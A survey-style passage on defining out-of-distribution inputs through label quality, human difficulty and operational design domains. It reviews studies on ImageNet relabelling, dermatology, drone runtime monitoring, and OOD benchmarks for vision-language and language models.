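Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images to allow several answers:

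1. They used the predictions of six models, together with the original label, to propose about seven labels per image.
2. They kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check.
3. Five people judged whether each proposed label was present, answering yes or no only if they were 95% sure.
4. A statistical model combined the answers, taking each person's error rate into account. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers discarded the 3,163 images left without a label.

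ReaL accuracy, the new measure, counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% on the original labels to 82.9% on this measure. A test based on the original labels would therefore mark many of its acceptable predictions as OOD and penalise a detector for accepting them. The original labels scored 90.0% on ReaL accuracy, slightly below the two best classifiers.

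Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same images from scratch with seven trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, found that 33.3% of images had several valid labels, and found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8%. A classifier that predicts the recorded label for one of those last images is scored as correct, even though no ImageNet label fits the image.

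The new labels raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, gained only 0.05 points and stayed at about 91%. The original labels had made the gap between the two models look larger than it was.

Sets of acceptable answers take a lot of work to produce and depend on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues found several labels on only 14.9% of images in Beyer and colleagues' version, less than half the share in their own. Volkov and colleagues' annotators first tried to label every visible object, including ones only a few dozen pixels wide. The team later restricted the task to objects that stand out at first viewing and repeatedly revised the class definitions as new problems appeared.

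Sets of valid labels can also be too lenient. One photograph of a barbershop has "wall clock" among its labels, which would satisfy someone searching for clocks but not someone who wants to know what kind of place it is. Volkov and colleagues partly address this by marking the objects that a person notices immediately.

In medicine, reducing several answers to one can make a model look better than it is. Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, found that merging such lists into one label led to severe overestimates of performance, because it ignored the chance that the chosen label was wrong. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) keeps the lists and compares both the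 models and each dermatologist with the diagnoses of the other dermatologists.

### Labels that outlast the evidence

When researchers blur or brighten a test image, they normally keep its label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* shows a photograph of a dog at increasing brightness and raises the question of whether the last, badly washed-out version is still a dog. The label "dog" is correct for the original scene, but a person who sees only the washed-out version may expect the system to answer "cannot tell".

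Medical labels can also differ from what people expect when they look at an image, because a diagnosis may rest on a biopsy and not on the photograph. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced dermatologists on 190 difficult skin images, which neural networks had consistently misclassified, and 80 easy ones, which every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. They also agreed less with each other on the difficult images.

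Poor image quality explains only part of this, since the dermatologists reported trouble with blurred or low-quality pictures in 18 of the 270 cases. Some labels may also be wrong. The researchers chose the difficult images because the networks disagreed with the labels, which would also select mislabelled images. In either case, a prediction that matches the label on one of these images is often not what an expert would expect from the picture.

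Labels would better record what people expect if annotators saw the degraded image itself and could decline to answer. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) compares annotations of murky images with annotations of clear versions of the same scenes. It warns that the clear versions may set an unrealistically high standard for badly degraded images, and that such clear versions rarely exist in practice.

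Collecting new labels for every corrupted image would be expensive. Applying 15 corruptions at five levels to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images produces 3.75 million images. At Peterson and colleagues' rate of 0.75 cents per judgment, five judgments per image would cost about $141,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because choosing among 1,000 classes takes longer than choosing among the ten in their study. A tester could save money by labelling only a sample.

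### Expected responses to new classes

The classifier of cats, dogs and trucks has no correct label for a photograph of a fox. One person might want it to refuse, another might want a broader answer such as "a dog-like animal", and a third might accept "dog" as the nearest match. Zhu and colleagues assume that people want it to refuse, and count every prediction on a new class as wrong.

Peterson and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-Far by assigning unfamiliar animals to CIFAR-10 classes, so that "horse" is the correct answer for a zebra and "deer" for a gazelle. Classifiers trained on distributions of human votes averaged 51.4% accuracy on it, and those trained on single labels averaged 49.4%. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, both groups would have zero accuracy on the zebras.

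Common labelling procedures cannot show whether people would prefer to classify an input or refuse to classify it. Participants in CIFAR-10H had to click one of ten names, so they could not have refused to classify a zebra if shown one. Cino and colleagues gave dermatologists an "Other" option for uncertain cases but excluded those answers from their analysis.

A class hierarchy allows broader answers and partial credit. If the classifier calls a fox a dog, the answer could earn more credit than "cat" and much more than "truck", because foxes and dogs are both canines. *SkinFlow* (2026) describes a similar approach to skin disease, which gives credit to a diagnosis in the same line of parent and child conditions as the correct one.

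Broader categories can also make labels more consistent. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator sorted camera frames by visibility, relabelled 232 of them three months later, and changed the exact label of 54%. Among the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 89% stayed in the same broad group, "good" or "poor". The study recommends choosing the level of detail according to how well people agree.

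Grouping classes makes the answer less informative, and someone has to decide which classes belong together. Under a biological hierarchy, "Caesar's mushroom" would get substantial credit as an answer for a death cap because both belong to the genus *Amanita*, even though Caesar's mushroom is edible and the death cap is deadly.

### Correct answers from misleading cues

Suppose 95 of 100 test photographs of dogs were taken on grass, and the classifier labels those 95 correctly because it has learned to associate grass with dogs. All 95 are ID under the human-expectation criterion. If someone then uses the classifier on photographs taken at a beach, it may fail on most dogs. Those failures would count as OOD under the criterion once they happened, but the earlier agreement did not indicate that they were coming.

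Beyer and colleagues found that classifiers exploit the habits of the people who made the dataset. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had learned to guess which valid label the dataset would contain, a skill that has no value to a user.

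One way to test for reliance on context is to remove it. Volkov and colleagues' annotators drew boxes around the objects they labelled, and the researchers tested models on the contents of each box alone:

| Model | Whole images | Largest object only | All objects, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

EVA-02 was 16 points ahead of Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, on whole images but slightly behind on crops of separate objects. Misleading cues are only one possible explanation for EVA-02's larger drop, since many of the cropped objects are small and EVA-02 had trained on full images. Context can also be good evidence, since a person may recognise a tiny sock only because it is on someone's foot.

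A more direct test would be to change the background while keeping the object, then check whether the prediction stays the same. Testers would have to create the altered images and decide which changes a person would consider irrelevant. Vote distributions and sets of acceptable answers cannot replace this test, because they describe only the answer and not how the model reached it.

### How serious an error is

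People also expect a system to avoid some mistakes more than others. Suppose a skin lesion has a 5% chance of being melanoma and a 95% chance of being a harmless mole. If we rate the harm of a missed melanoma at 50, a false alarm at 1 and a referral to a doctor at 0.5, the average harm is 2.5 for answering "mole", 0.95 for "melanoma" and 0.5 for a referral.

Among 1,000 such patients, the answer "mole" matches the label for 950. If all errors count equally, accepting that answer (50 errors) therefore scores better than rejecting it (950 errors). With the costs above, accepting "mole" for everyone costs 2,500, while referring everyone costs 500. Most doctors would expect the referral even though "mole" is the likeliest diagnosis.

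A score can represent this preference by giving each kind of error its own penalty, but somebody has to choose the penalties. If the penalty for a missed melanoma is only 5, answering "mole" has the lowest expected penalty. The number of penalties also grows quickly, since 1,000 classes can produce 999,000 different confusions. Testers can reduce the work by grouping errors, as *SkinFlow* does by applying stricter penalties to errors it classes as harmful.

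*Green Shielding* (2026) replaces the single reference diagnosis for a patient's question with a three-part set that accounts for both probability and risk. It also counts the diagnoses a model lists, so that a tester can spot a model that covers every danger by naming dozens of diseases.

### Whose expectations count

Experts and lay people may expect different labels for the same image. Volkov and colleagues changed one ImageNet label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". They confirmed the species only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, so most users would have accepted either name.

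Beyer and colleagues gave expert knowledge extra weight for this reason. For animal images, they counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater's vote, because ImageNet's makers had consulted expert websites. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) also treats experts as the standard. It describes models trained on volunteers' labels of wildlife photographs and tested on experts' labels.

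The choice of whose expectations to use matters most when a system is more accurate than its user. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. If the less experienced clinicians' answers defined what a person expects, a detector would have to reject the model's correct predictions wherever those clinicians were wrong. If expert answers were the standard, the detector could accept those predictions and reject the errors that an expert would notice.

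Expert judgment is therefore the better standard for what an image shows, but users can often better decide how specific an answer should be and which mistakes they can tolerate. A hiker may only need to know whether a snake is venomous, while a biologist needs to know the species.

Even expert labels depend on which experts are chosen. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists marked the visible signs of a common skin cancer in 204 images. Any two of the first three agreed almost completely on 74–78% of the images, but the fourth agreed with each of them on only 47–52%. The researchers also trained one AI tool on the first dermatologist's labels and another on a statistical combination of the dermatologists' labels. Only the second tool detected signs in 75 cases, and only the first did in 34.

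## Stating expectations as human difficulty or as operating conditions

A label records the expected answer for one image, but engineers can also state expectations for whole groups of inputs. They can measure how well people perform on a kind of image, since few users would expect a system to recognise what nobody can see. They can also list the conditions in which the system has to work, such as daylight or a maximum altitude.

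### A scale of human difficulty

Blur and noise are measured in different units, so their settings cannot show whether a blurred image is harder to recognise than a noisy one. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put distortions on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. They use human performance on undistorted images as the reference point because, they note, people have no fixed training set to compare an image with.

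Their OOD score is an effect size called Glass's delta. They first convert each accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, and then calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are the average logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. A score of −3 means that average performance is three standard deviations below normal.

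On undistorted images the average logit was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. Suppose four people each recognise 80% of the images at some level of blur. Their average logit is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the score is (1.39 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −2.7. If they each recognised 50%, the score would be −7.6. Because the score uses logits, it changes more when accuracy is near 100%. A drop from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of errors, lowers the score by 2.9, while a drop from 60% to 50% lowers it by 1.4.

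Xu and colleagues used human answers from *modelvshuman*, an existing dataset covering 16 object categories. They analyzed 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at one level, with four participants per condition. Accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in 58 conditions. The significance test can't show how much harder a condition was, because its result stops changing once all four people score below every baseline value. Thirty-nine conditions share the same p-value, 0.00154. Glass's delta can still rank these conditions, though an average over four people is imprecise.

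The scores fell into four groups when the researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to them:

- **Reference:** undistorted images and very mild distortions.
- **Near-OOD:** moderate losses of accuracy.
- **Far-OOD:** larger losses, at rates that vary between types of distortion. This group is the least distinct, perhaps because few conditions fall in this range.
- **Extreme-OOD:** the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance.

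In Xu and colleagues' study, "near-OOD" therefore means mildly hard for people, whereas in OpenOOD v1.5 it usually refers to new classes that resemble the training classes. Every image in the study shows one of the 16 known categories, so under the label criterion, even the unrecognisable ones would be ID for a classifier trained on those categories.

The extreme group partly answers the earlier problem of a washed-out photograph that keeps the label "dog". If people can only guess what an image shows at a certain level of distortion, a tester has good reason to treat "cannot tell" as the expected response.

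However, the score applies to a whole condition, not to a single image. An average accuracy of 80% could mean that all the images are slightly hard, or that four-fifths are easy and the rest unrecognisable. In the second case, as with the brightened CIFAR-10 images, no single decision would suit the whole condition. Scoring individual images would take many more judgments per image, as in the studies of annotator disagreement.

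### Whether models fail on the same images as people

Human difficulty would be a good guide to a model's reliability if the model failed where people do. Xu and colleagues tested this with 31 models. One of their measures, error consistency, shows how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce:

$$EC = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

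Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A second measure is how often they give the same wrong answer on images they both get wrong. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided that average by the same figure for pairs of people.

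In the near-OOD group, the errors of convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP were more human-like than those of vision transformers. In the far-OOD group, the errors of vision transformers and vision-language models were about equally human-like, and more so than those of convolutional networks. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion support the order given here.

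This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in their training data and the "vision transformer" group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. No model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

Making human-like errors is also different from being accurate. Vision transformers were often at least as accurate as other models, even though their near-OOD errors were the least human-like. Models were usually more accurate than people on the reference images, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. A condition that is easy for people can therefore be hard for a particular model, and vice versa.

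Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a system more predictable. But such errors may be harder to catch, because a person checking the output is likely to make the same mistake. Read literally, the human-expectation criterion would even accept a wrong answer that most people share.

### Human tolerance as a requirement

Even if human difficulty doesn't predict a model's errors, it can set a standard for the model to meet. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image should not affect a system's decision if it does not affect a person's. Their method has four steps:

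1. Apply a change such as frost, blur or noise to photographs at random strengths. Measure the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, using a standard estimate of how much visual information remains.
2. Show each image for 0.2 seconds to five people, who decide whether it contains a car.
3. Find the amount of change at which human accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the original photographs.
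4. Test the network on images changed by less than this amount. Its accuracy should be no lower than on the originals.

A second version of the requirement compares the network's predictions before and after the change. This version needs no labels for the test images.

The experiments tested eight kinds of change with about 2,000 people. When frost was added, people tolerated a visible change of up to 0.84 on ImageNet photographs, but only 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. A threshold measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

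The human limits also differ from the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the collection used in full-spectrum tests. Its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, while its noise, blur and frost don't reach those limits. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet-C without being tested on all the images that people can still recognise.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the failures on CIFAR-10 were large, with one network's accuracy falling from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

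The ImageNet failures are less informative. Under noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The standard error of this difference was 0.61 percentage points, so passing with 95% confidence would have required accuracy about one point higher on the noisy images than on the originals.

The requirement is also relative to accuracy on the original images, so a network that recognises only a third of them can pass if it still recognises a third of the altered ones. A user would need a separate minimum for accuracy on the originals.

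These thresholds can't directly serve as a detector, because measuring the visible change requires the original image, and a car driving through frost has only the frosted one. For checks during use, engineers need conditions that the system can measure itself.

### Operational design domains

Safety engineers call the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The idea began in the car industry and has spread to aviation. An ODD for a self-driving car might cover driving on motorways in daylight, with rain up to a set limit.

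*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how these limits define what counts as OOD. The evidence that a system is safe applies only within its ODD, so the system needs to detect when it is outside. Engineers can then plan a response, such as handing control to a person or switching to a simpler, safer mode.

Regulators have begun to turn this into formal guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 that expects developers to:

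- define the conditions that make up the ODD, and have experts review the list and its limits for correctness and completeness;
- collect training and test data in accordance with the ODD;
- build the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD;
- include the detection of OOD inputs among the system's requirements.

Monitoring has to cover both the range and the distribution of each condition. Suppose an ODD permits altitudes from 20 to 50 metres and the developers expect most flights to be near 40. A single flight at 21 metres is within the range, but a long series of them would depart from the expected distribution.

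EASA's approach combines a boundary that people choose with something close to the density criterion. Neither part depends on whether a prediction is right, so an ordinary photograph of a dog that the classifier mislabels as a cat can still satisfy every condition on the list.

EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define ODDs, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the driving scenarios used to develop ODDs for cars with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from data. In 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

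### From a list of conditions to checks on inputs

Torens, Jünger and colleagues built such checks for an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). A neural network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The researchers tested the system on a drone, with mannequins in place of people.

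| Condition | Permitted values | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20–50 m | Satellite position and a map of ground elevation |
| Speed | 0–10 m/s | Measured velocity |
| Camera angle | −10° to +10° | Tilt of the aircraft |
| Location | Marked areas of an airfield | Satellite position |
| Image properties | Values typical of the training images | Brightness, colour saturation, variety of grey levels and number of edges |

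The system treats the network's output as reliable only if every check passes. At a height of 60 metres, for example, it would treat the output as unreliable even if the network had correctly found a person. Each of the first four checks compares a measurement with fixed limits. The last applies the density criterion to four properties of the image instead of its pixels.

The researchers made twelve flights, several of them deliberately outside the permitted height, speed or camera angle. They labelled 587 images by hand and compared the network's performance on all of them with its performance on those taken within the limits. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found.

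| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits removed many of the images on which the network did badly. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, a serious rate for a system meant to prevent landings on people. The improvement also depends on how many flights broke the limits. If nearly all had stayed within them, the checks could have removed few errors.

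The test covered only part of the ODD. All the flights within the limits had a planned speed of 5 m/s and planned heights between 20 and 40 metres. The results therefore can't show how well the network works at 50 metres and 10 m/s, which the ODD also permits.

### Conditions missing from the list, the data or the sensors

No list covers everything that might go wrong. On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to blur the images. The planned height, speed and camera angle were within the limits, and brightness, saturation and the variety of grey levels were close to normal. Only the edge measure revealed the fault. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights.

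The researchers could detect the blur because they had thought to measure edges. They would have missed a fault that changed none of the listed properties. EASA's expert review makes such omissions less likely, but Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can fully specify an open environment in advance. Developers may also fail to specify everything they intend a system to do.

A condition can also be on the list but missing from the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for European roads:

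| Sign | Within the ODD? | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign | No | The developers did not design the system for it |
| Rare European sign | Yes | Too few training images |
| Another European sign | Yes | The network failed to learn it because of how it was trained |

A check that the car is in Europe would accept both European signs. The label criterion would also count them as ID if their classes were in the training set. A density detector might flag the rare sign but would be less likely to flag the other one. Only a criterion based on the prediction itself would count either sign as OOD because the network misread it.

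Combinations of conditions make full coverage even harder. Dividing height, speed, camera angle and brightness into five levels each gives 625 combinations, far more than twelve flights could cover. A dataset can include every height and every speed but no fast flights at low altitude, where motion blur may be worst. EASA therefore allows the limits on one condition to depend on another, so an ODD could set a lower maximum speed near the ground.

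Other conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. EASA notes that in camera-based systems, conditions such as the weather or the time of year have to be defined by their meaning instead of a numerical range. Torens and colleagues restricted their flights to daylight and good weather, but none of their checks measures the weather directly. Low colour saturation may indicate haze, or that the camera is pointing at grey concrete.

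A numerical check can depend on outdated information. Satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a simplified model of the Earth's surface, so the drone subtracts the ground elevation stored on a map. If the map omits a new building 15 metres tall, a drone at a calculated height of 30 metres may be only 15 metres above the roof, below the permitted minimum. Location is also only an indirect check of what the drone sees. The researchers kept the drone over the airfield partly because the background there was uniform, but a position reading can't show whether snow has covered the ground.

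Adding conditions and tightening limits reduce some of these risks but cause more unnecessary rejections. Hodge and colleagues stress that an OOD input is not always unsafe. In their example, a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work equally well under black ones. If its ODD required white ceilings, the system would discard good predictions because of a feature irrelevant to its task. But a network may have learned to rely on ceiling colour anyway, so engineers need to test whether colour affects its predictions before leaving it out of the ODD.

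## Applying the criteria to language and vision-language models

The tests in earlier sections rely on a known training set, a fixed list of classes and a recorded answer for each image. Large language models, which answer prompts with text, and vision-language models, which also accept images, often have none of these.

Companies usually keep the training data of their strongest models secret, so outsiders cannot estimate its density. Disclosing the data would only partly help, because it covers so much of the internet that it is hard to name a kind of text it lacks. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) write in *At the Edge of Understanding* that defining truly OOD datasets for such models is challenging. A team that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has an easier task because it can treat those documents as the training distribution.

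The label criterion fails because a vision-language model can write "fox" or any other word, so it has no fixed list of classes for an input to fall outside. Lin, Bai and colleagues therefore reject definitions based on absent categories in *OODBench* (2026). They argue that nobody can list the categories such a model has learned or verify that one is missing, and that a test made of extremely rare objects would often have little practical relevance.

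The human-expectation criterion can be applied without training data, but it requires an expected answer. A photograph of a fox has thousands of acceptable descriptions, and a description might name the animal correctly but get the season wrong. Testers therefore usually ask questions with short answers, or have a second model compare each reply with a reference answer.

### Objects that image-text models match poorly

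Lin and colleagues ask whether training is likely to have linked an object in a particular picture to its name. They count two kinds of object as OOD: those unrelated to the main subject of the picture, and those with an unusual form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. Their images come from four labelled collections of everyday and street scenes, and they select objects as follows:

1. Take an image and the name of an object that it contains.
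2. Use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each category name matches the image.
3. Flag the object if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher.
4. Call the case "hard" if both models flag it and "simple" if only one does.
5. Have people inspect samples of the result.

For a perfectly trained scoring model, the score ranks the possible captions $c$ of an image $x$ by

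$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose 1% of all captions mention a book, but 20% of captions for pictures like this one do. The value is then log 20, or about 3.0. If only 1% of captions for such pictures mention a book, the value is zero. A low score therefore means people would rarely mention the book when describing this picture, even if books are common in the training data.

The ranking rule in step 3 is strict if applied as written, because only one category can score highest. In a photograph of a person with a bottle and a cup, at least two of the three objects are OOD, though neither the density criterion nor the label criterion would give much reason to reject an ordinary bottle.

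The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each object appears in two of them, one asking whether the image contains it and one asking whether the image does *not* contain it. Always answering "yes" gives 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows accuracy for six of the ten models tested:

| Model | ID | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
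| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

GPT-4o scored 27 points lower on the hard questions than on the in-distribution ones. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard questions than on the simple ones, so the hard questions are not consistently harder. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and the figures may not hold for models released in 2026.

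Accuracy can also fall below 50%. On the hard questions from LVIS, a collection with many fine-grained categories, GPT-4o scored 41.7% and Gemini 35.2%. A model that overlooks an object and answers consistently gets both questions about it wrong, so it scores worse than a model that guesses.

Even yes-or-no answers can be hard to grade. Lin and colleagues searched each reply for "yes" or "no". When they asked GPT-4o whether a living-room photograph did *not* contain a book, it answered "no" and added that there was no book. The photograph does contain a book, so the reply matched the expected "no" even though its explanation was false. In another case, GPT-4o was asked whether an image did not contain a person. It answered "yes" and correctly added that the image contained people, but the expected answer was "no". Such mismatches may partly explain why asking GPT-4o to reason step by step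 lowered its accuracy on in-distribution questions from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### Difficulty built into the selection

Choosing objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly causes part of the drop in performance, because small or partly hidden objects are hard for most models, and some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP to process images. Lin and colleagues also tried selecting objects with one, three or four scoring models. Most of the tested models did worst on the set chosen by two, and the researchers took this as a sign that this set was closest to the models' true OOD data. That inference assumes OOD inputs are the ones models get wrong, which is close to the human-expectation criterion.

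To check that their objects were not merely difficult, they used an object detector to collect other hard cases from COCO, one of the four image collections. Only 206 of the benchmark's 5,079 hard cases from COCO were also in the detector's set. Across nine models, accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on the detector's cases and by 12 to 28 points on the benchmark's. The drop varied less between models on the benchmark, but this could be because its selection favours objects that are hard for image-text models in general.

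A more direct check used 50 open models trained on COCO images with disclosed training data. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, so Lin and colleagues repeated their selection on the training images and searched the accompanying text for each flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they found with 95% confidence that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of cases. This supports their claim that training rarely linked these objects to these pictures, but the models could have learned the same objects from other images. Many of the 50 are also different sizes of the same model, so their results are not independent.

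Nobody outside the companies can run this check on GPT-4o or Gemini. The researchers instead cite a similar drop in accuracy to argue that the data is OOD for these models. This result is evidence of a shared weakness, but it can't establish what the training data contained.

### Text known to be absent from training

Suresh and colleagues avoided the problem of secret training data by training their own model, a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then added typos to new stories, at most one per word, without changing the length of any word. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how a word was split into tokens.

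To see how the model processed the altered text, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. As with the brightened images in an earlier section, there was no obvious point at which the text became OOD.

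They combined this effect with the autoencoder's error in one score:

$$F = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term compares the model's internal state $x$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often it was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of zero. A high score therefore indicates an internal state that would have been unusual in training, so the score is a form of the density criterion. It still requires text to train the autoencoder.

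The researchers also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Misspelling words in a question to a language or vision-language model leaves the correct answer unchanged, so this is a covariate shift. But internet text is full of typos, so there is little reason to think that misspelled questions lie outside these models' training distributions. The human-expectation criterion better explains why the models' errors matter, since a person who knows the answer can usually read past a typo.

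### Typicality applied to prompts

Another way to work around undisclosed training data is to choose a different reference distribution. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 safe prompts and built a detector, T3, that treats prompts unlike them as potentially harmful. "In-distribution" then means similar to these prompts, whatever the language model saw in training.

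T3 uses three existing models to convert each prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then takes four measurements of how the new prompt relates to its neighbours. One is whether the prompt is close to any safe prompt, where "close" depends on how tightly other safe prompts surround that one. A simple statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the measurements into a score.

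Ganguly and colleagues take the idea for T3 from the typical set, but T3 uses distances between neighbours instead of density, so it is closer to KNN.

The false positive rate here is the share of safe prompts the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, the reverse of how earlier sections used FPR95. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the detector's rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best existing method. On a hate-speech collection, the rates were 3.5% and 61.7%.

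The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while both harmful collections consist of social-media posts. T3 could score well by recognising the style of a post without detecting harm, just as image detectors can respond to a dataset's source instead of its new classes. A fairer test would compare safe and harmful texts of the same kind. The researchers report 75% fewer unnecessary refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, which suggests that T3 does not reject everything that sounds dangerous. But it could still miss a harmful request that looks typical because it uses ordinary language, or reject a harmless question that looks atypical because its subject is obscure.

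### What people expect a model to be able to do

Users of a general-purpose model rarely know the right answer to every question they ask. They try a few questions, decide what the model is good at, and rely on it for similar tasks. This adds another kind of expectation, about whether the model will succeed.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people form expectations about which questions a model will answer correctly. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed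 likely to change them.

They show theoretically how a better model can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic, and the user relies on it only for that, so gets no wrong answers. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user assumes that it can do all three and gets 100 wrong answers.

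To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict people's estimates. They scored each prediction as

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer, $y$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to wrong answers. A weight of 1 suits a user who relies on the model when its chance of being right is at least 50%, and a weight of 99 suits one who requires 99%. The table shows average scores, rescaled so that the maximum is 1:

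| Model | 50% required | 90% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. The result at 99% is weaker than it appears because the score there depends almost entirely on how much people doubted wrong answers, and the implied average estimate for such answers is a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The gap of 0.013 is also based on 500 sampled pairs and on BERT's predictions of what people would think.

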